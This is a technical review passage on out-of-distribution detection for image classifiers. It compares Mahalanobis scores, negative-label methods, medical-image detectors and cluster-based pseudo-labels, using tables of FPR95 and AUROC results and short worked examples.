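Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, compared 21 encoders pretrained on broad data, with ImageNet as ID and five OOD sets. They measured Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, which requires ImageNet's labels, so the study does not test unlabelled detection. They also tried a relative version, which subtracts the distance to the centre of all the training data. The table gives average FPR95 for five encoders.

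| Encoder | Training | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, large | Labels | 25.3% | 26.9% |
| DINOv2, base size | No labels | 33.8% | 41.4% |
| ViT, base size | Labels | 35.7% | 37.6% |
| MAE, base size | No labels, then ImageNet labels | 43.5% | 41.7% |
| EVA02, base size | Filling in masked images | 53.4% | 44.0% |

The best encoder was trained with labels, but it was also larger than DINOv2. Between the two base-sized networks that used only one kind of training, DINOv2 was slightly ahead of the ViT with ordinary Mahalanobis distance and behind it with the relative version. Switching from the ordinary to the relative version moved DINOv2 from fourth to sixteenth among the 21 encoders. An encoder's rank on such a test is therefore weak evidence of the quality of its features unless the rank holds for several scores.

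The averages also combine very different results across OOD sets. With ordinary Mahalanobis distance, DINOv2's FPR95 was 1.4% for plants from iNaturalist but 77.3% for SSB-hard, whose classes are close to ImageNet's.

ImageNet accuracy predicted detection performance poorly. Janiak and colleagues found that measurements of the ID features, such as how many directions they vary in locally, predicted it better. They used these measurements to choose how strongly to shrink long feature vectors for each encoder, which lowered the average FPR95 from 40.4% to 37.2%. Scaling every vector to length one gave 37.6%, so most of the gain didn't require choosing a setting for each encoder.

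### When richer features hurt

An encoder trained on broad data records many attributes that have nothing to do with a given anomaly, and these can swamp a distance score, as irrelevant directions did with tabular data. Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen (2023), in *No Free Lunch*, work out a simple case. Normal inputs have d independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, and an anomaly is shifted by Δ in one of them. The score is the squared distance from the centre. It averages d for normal inputs, with a standard deviation of √(2d), and d + Δ² for anomalies. In standard deviations, the gap is

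$$\frac{\Delta^2}{\sqrt{2d}}$$

With Δ = 4, the gap is 2 standard deviations for 32 features but only 0.2 for 3,200. The AUROC falls from about 88% to about 56%, although the anomaly hasn't changed. Mahalanobis distance doesn't help because all the features already have the same variance.

*Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection* (2023) concludes from this model that no single pretrained representation can suit every task. It recommends using the smallest set of attributes that includes the anomalous one, but a user who hasn't seen the anomalies can't know which attribute that is.

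Reiss and colleagues also tested real features, first with nearest-neighbour distance and then with a linear classifier trained on labelled anomalies. The next table gives AUROCs for CSI, which was trained only on the normal images, and for DINO, a predecessor of DINOv2. In each test, the normal images shared one value of the attribute and the anomalies had other values.

| Attribute | CSI, neighbours | CSI, linear classifier | DINO, neighbours | DINO, linear classifier |
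|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 83.2% | 85.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Expression | 53.8% | 66.0% | 60.0% | 89.2% |
| Beard style | 50.8% | 87.8% | 60.6% | 94.2% |

DINO's features contained a lot of information about expressions, but nearest-neighbour distance didn't use it. This supports the earlier suspicion that features can contain information about held-out expressions even when the detection score on them is near random. DINO did better than CSI in every comparison, so the table doesn't show that richer features make detection worse.

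Using a small table of health records, Reiss and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour detection of diabetes improved as they went from one attribute to four, then got worse as they added the other four. However, they added the most relevant attributes first, so the last four were the least useful by design.

Another of their experiments bears directly on domain feature collapse. Unchanged ImageNet features detected photographs of a held-out person with an AUROC of 97.5%. After further training on head-angle labels, nearest-neighbour distance reached only 72.8%. A linear classifier on the same features still reached 100%, so the network had kept the information about identity. The differences between people had probably become small compared with the differences between angles. In the same way, domain information in a single-domain classifier could come to have little effect on a distance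 score.

### Fi-ImageNet-1k and the right words

*Fi-ImageNet-1k*, the benchmark drawn from ImageNet's validation set, gives a similar result for networks trained on captioned images. An earlier project had failed to assign 2,597 validation images to any ImageNet class. Two annotators examined each of these, and a third joined them to settle disagreements. They kept an image only if they could name its object and the object belonged to none of the thousand classes. One of the images they kept shows a Denison barb, a small fish that ImageNet had labelled an electric ray.

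Large encoders trained without labels did not solve this test. A linear classifier on frozen features from DINOv3, a network with 6.7 billion parameters, had an FPR95 of 64.4% with its best detection score. This means it accepted nearly two thirds of the OOD images when its threshold was set to accept 95% of in-distribution images. It still had the best result of the eight image classifiers. A ResNet-50 with 26 million parameters had an FPR95 of 80.2%.

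NegLabel, the method that reached 6.0%, needs a list of negative labels, the words for OOD objects. If $t_c$ are the names of the ID classes and $\hat t_m$ the negative labels, its score is

$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_c a(x,t_c)}{\sum_c a(x,t_c) + \sum_m a(x,\hat t_m)}, \qquad a(x,t) = e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(x,t)/0.01}$$

where a high value means a familiar image. Suppose the picture of the barb has a similarity of 0.20 to "electric ray" and 0.25 to "Denison barb". With just these two names, the score is 1/(1 + e⁵), or about 0.007, and the detector flags the image. If the only negative label is "bicycle", with a similarity of 0.10, the score is above 0.999 and the fish passes as familiar.

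The table shows FPR95 for different negative labels, for the best network and as an average over eight.

| Negative labels | Best network | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8% | 77.8% |
| Dictionary words unlike any ImageNet class | 68.9% | 74.6% |
| Lookalikes of each class, from a language model | 51.3% | 58.6% |
| True names of the OOD objects | 6.0% | 13.8% |

The dictionary method is designed to pick words far from every ID class, so it tends to leave out the lookalikes that matter here. Asking a language model for about 20 close relatives of each class works much better and requires no knowledge of the test images.

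The last row tests only the features, since no user would know the true names. The encoder matters there too, as the smallest CLIP network still had an FPR95 of 33.6%. These networks learned from captions, so the result doesn't show that DINOv2 or DINOv3 features would be good enough.

### Medical images with a frozen encoder

*MaRS* tests several label-free detectors on medical images, again with a fixed encoder. Di Salvo and colleagues' own method trains a small autoencoder on the ID features and scores the reconstruction error by Mahalanobis distance instead of summing its squares. This gives more weight to directions in which errors on ID images vary little. The table gives AUROCs.

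| ID → OOD | Nearest neighbours | Autoencoder | MaRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour cells → unrelated cell images | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tumour cells → other imaging devices | 91% | 86% | 93% |
| Tumour cells → other cancers and species | 80% | 78% | 83% |
| Adult chest X-rays → children's | 91% | 93% | 94% |
| Skin lesions → new kinds of lesion | 57% | 51% | 59% |

The detectors separate unrelated images perfectly but do only slightly better than chance on new skin lesions. They also respond strongly to a change of imaging device, which would cause false alarms in a hospital looking only for new diseases. The lesion test had 1,535 training images of varied conditions, so a larger collection might improve the result.

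A larger encoder didn't reliably help either. Mahalanobis++, which scales features to length one and uses class means, generally got worse on the X-rays and skin lesions when Di Salvo and colleagues moved from small to base-sized encoders, including versions of DINOv3. They suspect that the covariance matrix is harder to estimate with 768 features than with 384. Another possible reason, based on Reiss and colleagues' model, is that the additional features are irrelevant to the anomaly. MaRS was less sensitive to the encoder's size.

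Rare conditions are a further problem because a detector has few examples of what is normal for them. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, repeatedly resampled the ID images behind a distance score and measured how much each test image's score changed. The score's standard deviation was roughly σ/√n, where n is the number of ID images in the nearest class and σ is their spread in the direction of the test image. In their skin-lesion data, the smallest class had 80 images and the largest 4,693. With equal spread, a score that depends on the smallest class would vary about 7.7 times as much as one that depends on the largest. Scores for far-OOD images tended to be the most stable, but a detector can also give a new kind of lesion a stable score and accept it as ID every time.

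## Clusters in place of labels

Labels usually help a detector find new classes, but Garg and Wang argue that people don't have to supply them. They think a classifier detects unfamiliar images because it has learned a consistent way to divide its training data, and that any division may work if a network can also apply it to new ID images. They therefore group the training images automatically and train a classifier to predict each image's group number, called a pseudo-label.

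### From a photograph to a score

Take a photograph of a horse from CIFAR-10's training images. Training uses it in three steps:

1. An encoder learns features from all the training images without labels.
2. A clustering algorithm, k-means, divides the features into k groups. It starts with k centres, assigns each image to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats. Suppose the horse lands in group 7 of 20.
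3. A classifier learns to predict the number 7 from the photograph, using the ordinary classification loss.

The encoder's training is based on a method called Barlow Twins. As in SimCLR, the network receives two altered views of each image, but there are no negatives. The loss uses the correlation $C_{ij}$, measured over a batch of images, between feature i in one view and feature j in the other:

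$$L_{\text{BT}} = \sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} C_{ij}^2$$

The first term pushes each feature to agree between the two views. The second discourages different features from recording the same thing.

In *Guarding Barlow Twins Against Overfitting with Mixed Samples*, Bandara, De Melo and Patel (2023) found that long training with this loss can make the features worse, probably because the network memorises individual images. To counter this, they also train the network on blends of two images. If a blend is 30% horse and 70% lorry, its features should be close to 0.3 times the horse's plus 0.7 times the lorry's. On CIFAR-10, this raised the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier from 85.9% to 91.1%. Garg and Wang use this version.

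At test time, the detector ignores which cluster the classifier predicts. It measures how strongly the image activates one block of the network's layers. The block outputs M grids of numbers, called channels, and the score is

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{c=1}^{M} \sqrt{\sum_{w,h} \max(z_c(w,h),\,0)^2}$$

where $z_c(w,h)$ is the number at position (w, h) in channel c. If one channel contains 3, 4, −2 and 0, its norm is √(9 + 16) = 5. If a second contains 1, 0, −1 and 0, its norm is 1, and the score for the two is 3. A high value indicates a familiar image.

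*Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Yu, Shin and colleagues, 2022) introduced this score for classifiers trained with true labels. To choose the block, the method cuts training images into nine tiles, shuffles the tiles, and finds the block where the original images have the highest norm relative to the shuffled ones. Garg and Wang also choose the block by comparing ID images with altered copies, so their detector still relies on a guess about what anomalies look like.

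### Three points from a pilot study

Garg and Wang first tested their idea with MNIST digits as ID and Fashion-MNIST clothes as OOD. They trained classifiers on three kinds of label and used the feature norm as the OOD score for each classifier.

| Labels used in training | Test accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.7% | 84.3% | 46.6% |
| Clusters of the raw images | 94.2% | 93.2% | 31.9% |
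| True digits | 99.5% | 97.4% | 10.2% |

Detection improves with accuracy, as predicted. But two unrelated rankings of three items agree one time in six, so the pattern alone is weak evidence.

The first row also fits the argument poorly. A network trained on random labels learns no rule that carries over to new digits, so its accuracy on them is no better than guessing. Garg and Wang say that it failed to separate the two data sets, yet its AUROC was 84%, which is 34 points above chance. The network trained on true labels was 47 points above chance, so most of the detection in this test doesn't require generalisation. Digits and clothes also look very different, so the pilot provides little evidence on whether clusters would help to detect a new digit.

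### Larger tests

The next table gives average AUROCs on the benchmark that Graham and colleagues used for their diffusion detector. Each column is for a different ID data set.

| Detector | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Faces | House numbers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 61.5% | 44.6% | 51.4% | 63.8% | 55.3% |
| Autoencoder, Mahalanobis | 79.1% | 44.3% | 61.1% | 77.7% | 65.6% |
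| Density of states | 73.5% | 63.1% | 78.0% | 75.5% | 72.5% |
| Diffusion | 83.7% | 69.8% | 85.8% | 88.9% | 82.1% |
| Clusters | 84.7% | 79.0% | 86.2% | 90.8% | 85.2% |

Most of the lead over diffusion comes from CIFAR-10, where it is nine points. On the other three data sets it is two points or less. The cluster method is much faster, though, taking about 0.025 seconds for 16 images.

The benchmark is an odd test of the argument because, for the three colour data sets, the OOD images include mirrored and upside-down copies of ID images. Most users would want a detector to accept a mirrored image of a horse. The comparison also omits held-out classes and contrastive detectors.

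A comparison with true labels on CIFAR-10 supports Garg and Wang better. With house numbers, textures and several sets of scenes as OOD data, their best network trained on clusters had an AUROC of 95.4%, against 93.8% for the best one trained on true labels. A change of architecture can make a larger difference. In Yu and colleagues' tests with true labels, switching from a ResNet-18 to a wider, deeper network raised the AUROC of the same score from 94.4% to 97.3%.

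On ImageNet, Garg and Wang clustered features from DINO, which trains without labels, and trained a ResNet-50 with the clusters as labels. The ResNet-50 reached an AUROC of 90.4% when the OOD images were plants, textures and two sets of scenes, compared with 84.1% for nearest-neighbour distance and 77.2% for SSD. Yu and colleagues got 91.6% from a ResNet-50 trained on the true labels, so replacing the labels with clusters lowered AUROC by about one point.

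But DINO's clusters may be almost the same as ImageNet's classes. In *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation with Self-supervised Object-centric Representations* (2022), clusters of DINO's features matched the true classes for 83.1% of images from random sets of 200 ImageNet classes. Features from a network trained with labels did no better (82.2%). The ImageNet result therefore shows that an algorithm can come close to recovering some human labels, not that any consistent labeling rule would suffice.

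Separating the two claims would require training a network on a rule that is easy to learn but has little to do with the classes, such as sorting photographs by brightness. Rotation prediction on colon slides comes close to such a test. Networks learned the task well, but their features were of little use for recognising tissue. Both how well the rule generalises and what it depends on therefore seem to matter.

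### How many clusters

The user of k-means has to choose the number of clusters, and the choice has a large effect. The table shows the classifier's accuracy at predicting the cluster of test images, the gap between its training and test accuracy in percentage points, and the AUROC.

| Clusters | CIFAR-10: accuracy | Gap | AUROC | CIFAR-100: accuracy | Gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96.7% | 3.1 | 94.6% | – | – | – |
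| 10 | 95.1% | 3.4 | 94.0% | 88.7% | 5.3 | 74.5% |
| 20 | 93.8% | 2.9 | 95.4% | 87.1% | 5.6 | 76.3% |
| 50 | 89.3% | 4.7 | 90.1% | 85.4% | 5.1 | 79.3% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 4.3 | 88.0% | 84.6% | 4.3 | 85.7% |
| 200 | 80.7% | 8.4 | 79.0% | 79.0% | 4.5 | 86.2% |
| 500 | – | – | – | 53.2% | 5.5 | 78.6% |

Test accuracy is a poor guide to choosing the number of clusters. On CIFAR-100, going from 10 clusters to 200 lowers accuracy by ten points but raises the AUROC by twelve, and the most accurate classifier is the worst detector in the table. This goes against the simplest version of the claim that better generalisation means better detection. Accuracy is higher with fewer clusters because they are easier to predict, whether or not the network learns anything useful from them.

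Choosing the number of clusters by the gap works better. This gives 20 clusters for CIFAR-10, the best choice, and 100 for CIFAR-100, which is half a point below the best. The gap can't be the only criterion, because a single cluster would have no gap and the network would learn nothing from it. Garg and Wang treat the gap as a guideline for finding a reasonable range.

Since there is no single correct clustering, they also combined networks trained on 5, 10 and 20 clusters, taking the smallest norm across the networks for each channel. This raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 95.4% to 96.4%, while combining three networks trained on true labels gained only half a point. Different clusterings probably make the networks' mistakes less alike. Taking the minimum channel by channel is somewhat arbitrary, though, because channel 12 in one network has no connection with channel 12 in another.

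### True labels in the choice of encoder

Garg and Wang recommend choosing the encoder by its nearest-neighbour accuracy. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021), which introduced DINO, describes how this measure works. A classifier predicts a test image's class by a vote among the true labels of the stored training images closest to it, so the check needs labelled ID data.

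This is a mild form of label leakage, but it can matter. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC ranged from 79.4% with SimCLR's features to 86.2% with those of mixed Barlow Twins, the encoder with the highest nearest-neighbour accuracy. On ImageNet, three versions of DINO scored within half a point of one another, so the choice among them made little difference.

Some of the ImageNet accuracies also seem to come from a different measure. Garg and Wang list 75% for DINO's ResNet-50, but Caron and colleagues report 67.5% for nearest neighbours and 75.3% for a linear classifier, which also trains on true labels. The three encoders would still rank in the same order by accuracy as by AUROC if all the accuracies were nearest-neighbour figures.

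A user without labels could instead cluster each encoder's features, train a classifier on each set of clusters and compare the gaps. This would fit the paper's argument, but it takes much more computation.

### Why clusters inherit blind spots

K-means computes a cluster number from the features alone, so the number can't contain information that the features lack. If an encoder captures the person in a photograph but not their expression, the clusters will group photographs by person. The classifier receives the whole photograph, but it can predict the person without using the mouth. Label blindness in the encoder therefore carries over to the clusters, and the classifier's loss doesn't correct it.

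Clustering can also lose information that the features contain. Suppose one feature records a horse's pose as −3 or 3 and another records its breed as −1 or 1, with all four combinations equally common. With two clusters, splitting the images by pose leaves each one a squared distance of 1 from its centre, while splitting them by breed leaves a squared distance of 9. K-means minimises this distance, so it splits them by pose, and the classifier never has to learn the breed. With four clusters, it would separate the images by both pose and breed. This may be why CIFAR-100, with its many similar classes, needed so many clusters.

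Garg and Wang's own clusters show this tendency to group images by pose. One group of horses contains side views of whole animals, and another contains front and partial views. Bird images split into whole bodies and heads. Such groups could help detect an unusual pose, but the network can predict them without learning much about what distinguishes a horse from a donkey.

It is therefore unsurprising that true labels did better on adjacent OOD, a result Garg and Wang acknowledge and hope to change with better pseudo-labels. Better clustering could recover differences that the features already contain, but capturing any others would require changing the encoder. Even perfect clusters would not answer the objection in *Position* that a classifier trained only on familiar classes may not learn what distinguishes unfamiliar ones.

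### Earlier work with clusters

Cohen, Abutbul and Hoshen (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Class Labels*, had already trained a detector on clusters and tested it on a harder pair of data sets, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. They used a clustering method called SCAN, which starts from SimCLR features and trains a classifier to put each image in the same group as its nearest neighbours, while keeping the groups about equal in size. They then briefly trained a network, already pretrained on ImageNet, to predict the groups, and scored test images by their distance to the nearest training image.

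| Network | Labels for CIFAR-10 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, unchanged | None | 86.5% |
| ResNet-152 | k-means clusters | 87.3% |
| ResNet-152 | SCAN clusters | 93.3% |
| Vision transformer | SCAN clusters | 96.7% |
| Similar method by Fort and colleagues | True classes | 98.4% |

The quality of the clusters matters, since k-means added less than one point and SCAN added almost seven. SCAN's groups matched the true classes for 88.3% of images, so here too the pseudo-labels were close to the human ones. True labels still did better, scoring 98.4% against 96.7% for SCAN, which means the detector trained with SCAN's pseudo-labels ranked about twice as many ID–OOD pairs in the wrong order (3.3% against 1.6%).

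The pretraining also used labels. Both networks in the table learned from labelled ImageNet pictures, which include many of the same animals and vehicles as CIFAR. When Cohen and colleagues used 30 ImageNet classes as ID, they switched to CLIP to avoid this problem, though CLIP learns from captions. Training on clusters raised CLIP's AUROC from 93.8% to 99.4% for birds and from 94.2% to 95.9% for dogs, but lowered it slightly for places.

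Without pretraining, SCAN's features reached 90.2% on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, about the same as CSI's 89.2%, so clusters seem to help most when there is already a good network to adapt. Cohen and colleagues expect their method to do worse on fine-grained classes and, because SCAN assumes groups of similar size, on data where some classes are much larger than others. Medical collections often have both fine-grained classes and uneven class sizes.

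A more recent method, from *Learning with Mixture of Prototypes for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), groups the data while training the encoder. It represents the ID data by a set of learned central points, or prototypes. With CIFAR-100 as ID, its label-free version matched or beat two earlier supervised methods on several OOD sets. Those sets came from other collections, so they don't test detection of held-out classes either.

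### A few labels, or labels by another name

A small number of labels may be a practical compromise. The methods that *FA* tested on networks trained on captioned images use 16 labelled pictures per class, or 1,616 for the 101 dishes in Food-101. That is far fewer than in the full training set, but someone still has to know all the classes and find examples of each.

*APP* (2023) detects unfamiliar requests in text, starting from a few labelled ID examples. It assigns provisional labels (pseudo-labels) to a mixture of unlabelled ID and OOD texts, updates its classifier and repeats. It therefore needs unlabelled data that contains OOD examples, as DSV does for images. "Few-shot" can also mean a few OOD examples instead of a few ID labels, as in Sehwag and colleagues' few-shot version of SSD.

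The term "self-supervised" is just as ambiguous. *BootOOD* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes its detector as fully self-supervised, but the method starts by training an ordinary classifier on the true ID classes until each class forms a tight cluster of features, with all the clusters about equally far from the overall centre. It then makes artificial OOD features by blending the features of two images from different classes in random proportions. With ten classes in the ideal arrangement, a point halfway between two class centres is only two thirds as far from the overall centre as they are. An auxiliary loss trains the network to keep such mixtures close to the centre, so that real OOD images may end up there too.

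The self-supervised part creates artificial outliers without real OOD data, but the detector still uses class labels to train the classifier and to choose which pairs to mix. Its AUROC on near OOD was 92.4% for CIFAR-10 and 83.1% for CIFAR-100, but these supervised results don't show what is possible without labels. Cluster assignments could replace the class labels in both steps, but the mixtures would then fall between clusters. If two clusters contained horses in different poses, mixing them would produce an "outlier" that might look like a normal horse.

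*BootOOD* also gives a reason for caution about feature norms. Wang and colleagues tried five OOD scores on their trained networks, and the length of the final feature vector was the best on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, however, its AUROC was 43.1%, worse than guessing. Garg and Wang instead use the norm of a selected block, which should avoid some of these failures, since Yu and colleagues found that the last block is often the wrong one to use. But even the selected block's norm did worse than maximum softmax probability (84.6% against 88.4%) when Yu and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against photographs of places. They attribute this to the two sets of images being similarly complex, so that they differ mainly in what they show.
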